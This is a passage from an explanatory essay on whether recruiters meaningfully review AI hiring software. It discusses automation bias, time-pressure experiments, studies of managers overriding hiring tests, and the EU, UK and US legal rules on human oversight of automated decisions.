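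A rising override rate can also mislead. When $C$ goes from 0.1 to 0.3, the recruiter opens only the closest calls, which are 16% of applications instead of 41%. She overrides a smaller share of all recommendations, but her override rate among opened applications rises from 27% to 40%. Opened applications are normally the right denominator, but here an employer using that rate could think she had become more independent, even though her detection rate fell from 88% to 50%. The employer would also need to see the drop in the share of applications she opened.

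The recruiter misses the errors that the software is most confident about. At $C = 0.1$, she never opens an application that the software gives less than a 10% chance of being good. If the software confidently marks down drivers without refrigerated experience, she will miss them however carefully she reads the borderline cases.

This assumes that she can see the software's confidence in each recommendation. If she saw only "advance" or "reject", she would give every recommendation at $a = 3$ the same 12.5% chance of being wrong. She would check everything while $C$ was below 0.125 and nothing once it rose above that, so a slightly tighter target could end the review altogether.

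The main theoretical result in Dell'Acqua's paper is that more precise software can lead to worse final decisions. At $C = 0.1$, increasing $a$ from 2 to 3 raises the software's accuracy from 75% to 87.5%, but final errors rise from 1.0% to 1.6% because the recruiter investigates 41% of the recommendations instead of 80%. At $C = 0.3$, the same improvement cuts final errors from 9.0% to 6.2%. In this model, then, better software reduces a hurried recruiter's errors but can increase those of a recruiter with plenty of time.

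The least realistic assumption is that a recruiter who checks is always right. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, allow for mistakes. Their reviewer accepts the AI's advice if

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the human are right, $\lambda$ is the cost of effort, $\gamma$ the reward for a correct answer and $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong one. With a perfect human, a reward of 1 and no penalty, this becomes Dell'Acqua's rule. Now take a recruiter who would be right 90% of the time, with an effort cost of a tenth of $\gamma + \beta$. She accepts any recommendation that is at least 80% likely to be right, even though she would do better herself. Holstein and colleagues point out that this is rational, and conclude that the remedy lies in incentives more than in training.

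In one experiment, 180 people classified distorted images with AI advice. They relied less on wrong advice when they could earn a bonus for solving images themselves in cases where the AI was unsure. A flat bonus on every image led participants to game the bonus instead. The experiment suggests that rewards affect how much people check AI advice, but it doesn't measure the effect of time pressure because everyone had the same five-minute limit.

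### What happened when recruiters had better software

Dell'Acqua tested his prediction on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelance platform for an average of about $40 an hour. Each had at least a year's experience and reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, choosing whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills, so every decision had a right answer. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

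Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was: about 75%, about 85%, or over 99%. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, each AI group's figure for accuracy, time and clicks is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that AI.

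| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence, 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | 8.72 | 8.23 | 8.12 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a highly significant difference. They also clicked slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

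Their advantage in accuracy is doubtful. Their decisions were correct one percentage point more often than those of recruiters with the 85% AI, a difference that is far from significant (p = 0.52). The gap is borderline significant only on the 10-point scale (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). That scale also gives credit for being confident when right, which matters less to applicants than whether they get an interview.

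"Falling asleep" is also slightly misleading. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI, so the better software didn't measurably reduce their effort. The weaker software increased it. The 85% AI also didn't make decisions worse than having no AI, contrary to the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with that AI were 2.1 points more accurate than the control group, though this difference was not significant either.

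Recruiters using the 85% AI were right in about 74% of decisions, while the AI alone would have been right in 85%. Collins highlights this gap, which the paper plays down, and argues that for a simple prediction task like this the employer should take the recruiter out. That is fair for a job with one measurable criterion and software of known accuracy, but in most vacancies an employer knows neither which candidates are good nor how often the software is right.

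With the AI that was 75% accurate, recruiters followed 53% of recommendations, which is puzzlingly low given that they ended up about 75% correct. Someone who ignored the AI and was also right 75% of the time would have agreed with it in about 63% of cases, if their mistakes were independent of the AI's. If both figures for the recruiters are accurate, they caught around 95% of the AI's errors but overrode about 31% of its correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who got 72% right unaided, so it is safer not to treat the 53% as a precise measure of reliance.

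Experience seems to have made a difference, but the evidence is weak. Among recruiters who said they had considerable HR experience, the share of correct decisions rose by 3.1 points with the 75% AI and 1.0 with the 85% AI. Among the rest, it rose by 0.4 and 2.5 points. With the near-perfect AI, it rose by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the others, which fits the paper's explanation that experienced recruiters were more inclined to rely on their own judgment. But the less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, about 12 per condition, and the paper reports no test of whether the two groups differed.

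The abstract also says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. But the tables show that the weaker AI's effect on accuracy hardly changed between the first 16 scored applications and the last 16. The extra time recruiters spent because of it fell from about 12 seconds to 8.

Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. One of his objections is that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several words as well as in the percentage. Recruiters were told that one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so it is unclear whether they were reacting to the wording or the percentage.

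No journal version or replication of the study seems to have appeared. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent retrospective from the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" but still cites the 2022 working paper. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua's later article in *Organization Science*, also cites the working paper.

The experiment also put recruiters under little time pressure. They had about an hour for 44 applications, or 82 seconds each, and used 19 to 30 seconds on average. The experiment supports the idea that recruiters adjust their effort to the software, but it doesn't show how they would react to a speed target.

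### Experiments with a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had online participants choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. For each puzzle, participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown that turned red when it ran out. They could keep working after that, so the countdown resembled a pace figure on a recruiter's dashboard more than a deadline.

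In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. "Poor advice" in the table means advice that recommended a wrong or second-best medicine. A second-best choice earned half a point for accuracy.

| | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timers | Accuracy | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| AI advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
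| Own answer, then AI advice | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came first, the timers cut the time per puzzle by almost half and lowered accuracy by only three points. But participants followed 59% of the poor advice instead of 41%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008). An employer that tracked only speed and average quality would have missed this. Average accuracy fell so little because the AI was usually right, so copying it was a fairly good way to save time. Accuracy fell by 15 points among people without AI, who had no advice to copy.

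Participants still sped up when they had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, but by less.

The first experiment gives weaker support. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Those who saw the advice first followed 56% of the poor advice with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked against the timer, they stayed fast after it disappeared. If recruiters behave the same way, they may not go back to reading carefully when an employer drops its speed target in a quiet month.

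The effect of time pressure also depends on when it is applied. Swaroop and colleagues summarise a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could reconsider. Shortening the time for the first answer did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, while shortening the time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. The quickest choice depends on the screen design, and in most hiring software it is to accept the recommendation.

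Experiments in pathology come closer to professional work. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that participants depended more on AI advice under time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found a significant increase in dependence. Time pressure hurt performance less when people had AI help. *Stuck on Suggestions* doesn't present automation bias as the main bias in its participants' decisions, but suggests that time pressure makes the consequences of automation bias worse.

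Some researchers now treat the effect as established. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, gave 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 people four hours. It assumed that the hurried group would rely on AI more, and judged the measure by whether it showed this. The paper cites seven earlier studies as "robust evidence", including the work by Swaroop and colleagues. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable when people see the advice first, but the mixed results above are a reason not to assume it for every design.

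More time doesn't guarantee better review. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, yet they tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. The increase in following wrong advice was a trend rather than a firm result, but it runs against the model by Holstein and colleagues, in which higher stakes should make people defer less. Perhaps some participants spent the extra time persuading themselves that the AI was right.

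### Busy periods at Jobindex

No study seems to have randomly assigned working recruiters to different speed targets. Wilson gave every participant four minutes, and Dell'Acqua varied the software. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments that randomised whether recruiters saw reports from AI interviews, not how fast they had to work.

Jobindex's instruction to spend less time per job in busy periods is the nearest thing to field data. Kaya and Bogers call this "a plausible explanation" for why their monthly parity ratios fluctuate, but they didn't test it.

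Hurry can't be the whole explanation for the monthly changes in the ratios. That explanation has been applied to every monthly series, including the ratios for the AI's recommended lists, which a hurried recruiter can't change. In the jobs where recruiters checked the recommendations, the ratios for the AI's lists and for the people recruiters contacted were strongly correlated from month to month. Something that affects both, such as the mix of vacancies, probably accounts for part of the movement. If busy months also bring different kinds of jobs, a comparison of busy and quiet months would mix the effect of hurry with the effect of the jobs.

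Jobindex could learn more by comparing how the same recruiters handled similar jobs in busy and quiet weeks, and how long they spent on each. A trial that gave randomly chosen recruiters a looser target for a month would be better. Until somebody runs one, the claim that speed targets make recruiters defer to software rests on a model, experiments with other tasks, and how much easier it is to agree than to override.

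### The case for speed

Applicants have reasons to want a fast review. A driver who is out of work needs an answer soon, and a good driver may take another job while the haulage company is still reading applications. If each review is slow, fewer people may get one. *Better Together* considers some filtering by rule of thumb "unavoidable" when thousands of people apply, and careful review of some applications doesn't help the people whose applications nobody opens.

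At the average pace, participants who saw the advice first got through about 16 alien puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. With timers, they scored roughly 22 points instead of 12, but they also followed poor advice about seven times instead of three, which is the kind of mistake that review is supposed to catch.

Suppose the haulage company has 340 unopened applications, 34 of them from drivers who deserve an interview, and the recruiter has three hours to read a random selection. At three minutes each, she gets through 60. If she recognises 90% of the good drivers among them, she finds about five. At one minute each, she gets through 180, and even if she recognises only 60% of the good drivers among them, she finds about 11. She will probably also invite more unsuitable drivers, whom the depot manager will then have to interview.

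Reading faster helps in this example because the recruiter uses the time she saves to read more applications. A target for vacancies closed per month gives her no reason to do that, since she can meet it without opening any of the 340 applications.

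## Checking overrides against hiring outcomes

In the last example, we assumed that 34 of the 340 unopened applications came from drivers who deserved an interview. A real employer doesn't know that number or which of its recruiter's overrides were right. It could ask a second recruiter, but she may make the same mistakes. A more convincing check is to see how the people it hired did in the job.

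### Managers who overruled a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li checked overrides against hiring outcomes in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), using records from 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers couldn't name the job, but compare it to data entry, test grading and call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and responses to situations at work. An algorithm then rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers related to their performance. About 48% were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged HR managers to consider the colour, but let them hire whoever they preferred.

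The test seems to have been useful. Firms introduced it at different sites at different times, and it made new workers stay about 25% longer. Longer stays matter to the firms because they pay for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

A manager makes an exception when she hires someone with a worse colour while an applicant with a better one goes without a job. If $H$ is the number of people she hires from a colour and $U$ the number she leaves unhired, then

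$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{H_{yellow}\,U_{green} + H_{red}\,(U_{green} + U_{yellow})}{\text{largest number of exceptions possible}}$$

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow over the three remaining greens counts as three exceptions. She could have made at most 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16%.

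Hoffman and colleagues found an average exception rate of 22% across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants. The data don't record overrides, so the researchers inferred the exceptions from who got the jobs. This rate isn't comparable to an employer's own override rate, because a single hire can count as dozens of exceptions and the denominator isn't the number of recommendations someone reviewed.

Managers might make exceptions because they know something the test missed, or because they are biased or mistaken. The paper's model combines these possibilities by giving the manager a payoff from each hire:

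$$U_i = (1-k)\,a_i + k\,b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the applicant's value to the firm and $b_i$ is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misleading impression from the interview. The weight $k$ runs from 0 for an unbiased manager to 1 for one who ignores the firm's interests. Good information about $a_i$ and a high $k$ both lead a manager to make more exceptions, but good information improves her hires and a high $k$ makes them worse. If the managers who make the most exceptions have the worst hires, better information can't fully explain the exceptions.

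Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who left about 6% sooner, or roughly six days sooner for someone who would otherwise have stayed 99 days. Sites with more exceptions also gained less from the test, which lengthened tenure by about 25% at a site with an average exception rate but by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above the average.

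The output of 62,427 workers at six of the firms showed no sign that managers had accepted shorter tenure to get faster workers. People hired by managers who made more exceptions produced slightly less per hour, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The study's data show who started work but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the hire looks like an exception even though no green was available. The result held when the researchers used only groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely.

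The result may not apply to language models that score CVs. The job test asked applicants new questions, and its designers chose the most informative ones using data on who later did well in the same kind of job. A language model compares a CV with a job description, and may have had no data on who did the job well. If its score is less informative than the test, managers whose exceptions made hiring worse at these firms might improve hiring by overruling the model.

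### The outcomes nobody sees

When a recruiter hires an applicant rated yellow over one rated green, the employer can see how long the hired applicant stayed but not how long the rejected one would have stayed. The employer also has no performance data on rejected applicants, so its records can't show which rejections were mistakes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose two haulage companies each receive 100 applications. At each company, the software recommends 40 drivers, the recruiter accepts every recommendation, and the company hires all 40. After a year, 32 of the 40 hires at each company have worked out well.

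| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired drivers who worked out | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Rejected drivers who would have worked out | 6 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Wrong recommendations | 14 | 50 |
| Good drivers expected from hiring 40 at random | 15 | 30 |

Each company sees only the first row of the table, so both might conclude that their software is right 80% of the time. Company A's software finds more than twice as many good drivers as a lottery would, but Company B's finds only two more than a lottery, and half of its recommendations are wrong. A company therefore can't calculate the recruiter's detection rate from hiring outcomes alone, because nobody knows how many errors there were to detect.

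When a recruiter promotes a driver on the shortlist and the company hires him, it finds out whether she was right, but it usually never finds out whether a demotion was right.

Even promotions are easy to misjudge. Say a recruiter promotes five drivers, and three of them (60%) work out, compared with 80% of the drivers the software recommended. Her overrides look bad, but the five probably replaced drivers near the bottom of the recommended list. If only two of the drivers they replaced would have worked out, her overrides gained the company one good driver.

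One way to recover some of the missing outcomes is a lottery near the cutoff. If the cutoff is rank 40, the company could take the drivers ranked 31 to 50 and draw ten of them at random to advance. It could then see how some drivers from below the cutoff perform. To test overrides directly, the company could limit the lottery to drivers about whom the recruiter and the software disagree, and let the draw decide whose choice to follow. The company would still learn nothing about a driver ranked 300, and the method is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60%, the company would need outcomes for about 80 people in each group.

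If a company assigns applications to recruiters at random, it can also compare a lenient recruiter with a strict one. Say the strict recruiter advances 30 of her 100 drivers, and 27 work out. The lenient one advances 50 of a similar 100, and 39 work out. The lenient recruiter's 20 extra drivers include 12 good ones, so about 60% of the drivers whom only the strict recruiter would reject are worth hiring. This assumes that the lenient recruiter would also advance everyone the strict one would. The company still has no outcomes for the 50 drivers the lenient recruiter rejects. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers in a similar way, but applicants weren't randomly assigned to those managers, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups.

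A few of the missing outcomes are available because the firm hired some passed-over applicants later. Green applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, though this estimate is imprecise. Compared with red applicants hired as exceptions, passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellow applicants about 12% longer. Outcomes are still missing for applicants who were never hired, and those applicants may have been weaker.

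A quicker remedy is to have someone judge candidates at a later stage without knowing their scores. The depot manager could interview drivers without knowing which ones the software had recommended and which ones the recruiter had promoted. She would give her verdict within weeks, and she couldn't defer to the software. But her verdict would still be an opinion about the driver rather than a record of his work, and she would see only the drivers who reached an interview.

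### Three recent field studies

*Better Together* uses a blind judge of this kind. Its experiments took place on the recruitment platform micro1, which employs or is otherwise affiliated with two of the four authors. For the first experiment, the researchers advertised four technical jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited all the applicants to an interview with an AI. They randomly assigned the 1,108 who completed it to one of two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's CV and a score for how well it matched the job. The other also saw a report on the AI interview, which rated each skill and gave an overall score from 0 to 100.

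The recruiters drew up shortlists. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists and passed or failed them without knowing which kind of recruiter had chosen each one. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference of 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, is barely statistically significant.

The second experiment added the AI interview to the normal hiring process for a junior software engineer job. The job drew 34,493 applications, but the main result comes from only 70 finalists. About 19 of 35 passed in the AI group and 12 of 35 in the other group. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level, although the 2025 version of *Better Together* marks it as significant.

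The two versions also differ on whether recruiters in the second experiment's AI group saw the CV score. They didn't according to the 2025 version, but they did according to the revision. This matters here because recruiters can't override a score they haven't seen.

In the first experiment, recruiters with the interview report chose people with lower CV scores but better ratings from the AI interviewer. They may have been using their own judgement to overrule the CV score, or they may have been following the AI interviewer instead. The report did seem to contain useful information. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of such judgements. But the researchers have no data on performance after hiring, so they can't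 tell whether people who passed the interview went on to do the job well. They also regard their results as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve, because they tested it on junior technical roles, where CVs are least informative.

Jabarian and Henkel followed applicants for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines into their jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports that 67,056 of 70,884 applications were eligible for random assignment, and that the main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to a human or AI interviewer. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, or about one more offer per 100 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. A 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper adds that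 the people hired were no less productive.

The experiment varies the interviewer and does not test a ranking. Its registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), describes the variation as "who conducts the interview".

The comparison is also complicated because recruiters in the human group assessed only interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group assessed interviews they had taken no part in. Recruiters gave the AI-led interviews fewer low scores and more medium ones, and relied less on the interview and more on the language test when deciding. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having one party ask the questions and another judge the answers, which an employer could arrange without AI. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm where it took place.

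Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared how recruiters and AI judged the same interviews. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to five set questions, and 40% of those invited did so. In a control group with no interview, 85% confirmed they were still interested. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts of 1,019 interviews, and professional recruiters watched or listened to the same interviews and scored them on the same criteria. The recruiters didn't know about the AI's scores.

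About a year after the applications, Avery and colleagues searched LinkedIn for the candidates, regardless of score, and found around 80% of them. This gave them outcomes that an employer normally never sees. A candidate whom the AI scored one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. With both scores in the same analysis, the figures were 6.8 points for the AI and 0.9 for the recruiters. The difference between the two is only borderline significant (p of about 0.08), and the AI's score alone explained just 2% of the variation in who found a new job.

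Finding a new job is also a questionable measure of a candidate's quality, because it depends on other employers' judgement. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform at the time. If any of them considered these candidates, the tool's scores may have influenced the outcome they were supposed to predict.

The AI's score also reflects human judgement, because the AI learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Its score therefore resembles an average of many people's opinions, while the score it was compared with usually came from one recruiter. Averaging several recruiters' scores might have narrowed the gap.

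| Study | What it tests | Who made the final decision | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together*, first experiment | Showing recruiters an interview report with scores | Blind hiring manager | Passing the final interview |
| *Better Together*, second experiment | An AI interview and its scores together | Blind hiring manager | Passing the final interview |
| Jabarian and Henkel | The interviewer | Recruiter | Job offer, starting work, staying a month |
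| Avery and colleagues | Interview format, and human and AI scores, separately | Whichever employer later hired the candidate | New job or role within about a year |

None of these studies recorded overrides, so none can show whether recruiters improve hiring when they disagree with the software.

### Whether discretion improves hiring

The main evidence against discretion comes from the managers who overruled the job test. They had interviews and CVs as well as the test's colour ratings, yet those who departed most from the ratings hired workers who left sooner. The recruiters in the study by Avery and colleagues added almost nothing to the AI's prediction. Their scores for all five answers were highly correlated with their score for the first, which suggests that they formed an impression early and kept to it. *Better Together* also cites a study by Cowgill in which a machine-learning screener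 chose better candidates from CVs than human reviewers did, and selected more people with unconventional backgrounds for interviews.

Recruiters may be right to override the software when they have relevant information that it lacks. Hoffman and colleagues accept that such information may matter more in complex jobs than in the simple, solitary work they studied. They cite Li and Agha's research on scientific grants, in which reviewers' judgements contained useful information that CVs and other quantitative measures lacked. The HR managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A depot manager who works with her drivers every day finds out much sooner when she has made a bad hire.

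The study by Avery and colleagues is weak evidence against this kind of discretion. Its recruiters scored recorded answers to set questions by set criteria. They couldn't call a former employer or ask a candidate to explain a gap between jobs. The study shows that people can be worse than software at scoring an interview, which is a different task from finding information the software didn't have.

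Managers who overruled the job test may have known something useful. Among all the workers who had left, greens had stayed 11% longer than yellows, and yellows 20% longer than reds. The gaps were smaller when managers had chosen someone with a worse colour over someone with a better one. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows 12% longer than the reds. So managers may have picked some of the better yellows and reds, though not good enough ones to justify the exceptions. This is only a hint, because the 11% and 20% figures don't account for differences between sites.

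On balance, the evidence supports limiting exceptions when an employer hires many people for the same simple job, uses a test shown to predict how they turn out, and has managers who rarely hear how their choices worked out. It doesn't support a ban, because the study compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, not with managers who made none. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work by Frankel in which the best policy can be to cap the number of exceptions. An employer that has never compared its CV scores with the performance of its hires has much less reason to restrict its recruiters, because it doesn't know whether the scores predict performance.

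The research also lacks data on why managers made exceptions. An employer that records its recruiters' reasons could compare how drivers turn out when an exception was based on a fact, such as a former manager's praise, with how they turn out when it was based only on a good impression. It might find that it should keep the first kind of exception and discourage the second.

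## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An employer that limits how often recruiters can override the software's recommendations may make better hires and still break the law, because some laws require the reviewer to have real power to depart from them. None of the main laws on hiring software in the EU, the UK or the United States sets a minimum override rate. A careful review can take a decision outside European data protection law's rules on automated decisions, but the employer still has duties under the EU's AI Act and American discrimination law.

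### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. If the haulage company's software rejects a driver and nobody looks at his application, Article 22 applies. If a recruiter clicks "approve" on the rejection first, the company has to show that she actually reviewed the application.

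In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results without influencing them. The authorities also want the employer's data protection impact assessment (a written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for this kind of processing) to record how far people are involved in the decision, and at what stage.

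In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank using the score "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision, but the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If the score had not counted as a decision, the applicant might not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

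The ruling was about credit, and the Court didn't define "draws strongly", so how far it applies to hiring is uncertain. But the earlier vacancy with 400 applicants is a close parallel. The software recommended rejecting 360 drivers and the recruiter promoted two of them, so a poor rank led to rejection in 99.4% of cases. The company's own records would prove this. The company could still answer that its recruiter had good reasons for reaching the decisions the software recommended, but it would need evidence that she had assessed the drivers, and it has none for the 340 applications she never opened.

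Unlike SCHUFA, a separate company that calculated scores for its own business, a hiring vendor usually processes applications on the employer's behalf. In that case, the employer would normally be responsible for both the score and the rejection.

Failing the test doesn't always make the rejection unlawful. Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The employer must still let rejected applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An employer with 400 applications would find it harder to argue that it had no alternative.

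An employer can't use an override rate to prove that it complies with Article 22, because the rate doesn't show whether the recruiter had the relevant information or used it. The rate can be evidence against the employer, though, if recruiters reject almost everyone with a poor score.

### What the AI Act adds in December 2027

The AI Act can treat a hiring tool as high-risk even when hiring decisions aren't solely automated. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include software meant for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. A tool that grades drivers on their CVs does that, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

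The duties for hiring systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, employers in the EU mainly have to comply with the GDPR.

Article 14 is aimed at providers, the companies that develop the software. They must design it so that the people overseeing it can

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
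- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
- stop it.

A display that hides rejected candidates from the recruiter would be hard to defend under this article, because she can't reverse a recommendation she doesn't know about. A login page could easily include a warning about automation bias, but people in experiments have followed biased or wrong advice, so there is little reason to expect the warning to help much.

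Article 26 covers deployers, here the employers using the software. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't list time as a requirement, but a recruiter whose target leaves her only a few seconds per application arguably lacks support. Employers must also monitor how the system works, keep any of its logs they control for at least six months, and tell candidates that they are using it.

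Evidence of compliance would include training records, a description of who may override what, and the logs. The override rate could help an employer monitor its recruiters, since a sudden fall might mean they had stopped checking. But a recruiter who had no power to move candidates up the shortlist could still have a respectable override rate from moving them down, and her employer would still be in breach.

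### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An employer judging this has to consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

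Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A British employer may generally make significant decisions by software alone, unless the decisions rely on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But it must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiter is involved will probably do none of these things. Many of the employers the ICO questioned seem to have held that mistaken belief.

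In its guidance on AI and data protection, written before the 2025 Act, the ICO asks for active reviewers who weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account. They need the authority and competence to override the recommendation. The ICO applies much the same ideas in its report on recruitment, and it consulted on updated guidance in 2026.

The same guidance comes closer than any of these laws to using an override rate. It tells organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the software's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. A recruiter who agrees with everything does not fail this test if she can show how she assessed the candidates. A few overrides don't protect a recruiter who can't show this.

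The test also applies to each decision, not to the vacancy as a whole. The manager who studied the green scores and glanced at the red ones may have been meaningfully involved in choosing whom to interview, but not in rejecting the candidates with red scores. An average over all the scores would hide the decisions that applicants are likely to challenge.

### City and state rules in the United States

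No federal law requires an employer to have a person review software's recommendations about job applicants. Cities and states have made their own rules, and they use human review for different purposes.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that definition only if the employer relies solely on its score or label, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer with a covered tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but doesn't test the recruiter's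 decisions.

The law therefore requires nothing of the reviewer, and an employer can escape it by saying that her judgement outweighs the software's. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. A missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law or that it doesn't use a tool the law covers, and an outsider can't tell which. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity.

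Enforcement hasn't settled what the law requires of a human reviewer. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation for each day. But the city had found only one case of non-compliance among 32 companies when the state comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025. His staff reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. If an employer claims to give a label little weight but its recruiters almost never depart from it, the override rate might help an inspector to ask why. A low rate wouldn't disprove the employer's claim, because other criteria may lead recruiters to the same choices.

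California has two sets of rules that treat human review in opposite ways. The state's Civil Rights Council brought in employment regulations in October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, so a tool is still covered when a recruiter reviews its output. They don't require a human reviewer. They confirm that the ban on discrimination applies when an employer uses such a tool, and they require the employer to keep the tool's data, along with applications and other selection records, for four years. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a lawsuit.

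The other rules come from California's privacy regulator, and businesses already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. These rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. A business avoids them only if its reviewer

1. knows how to interpret and use the output;
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

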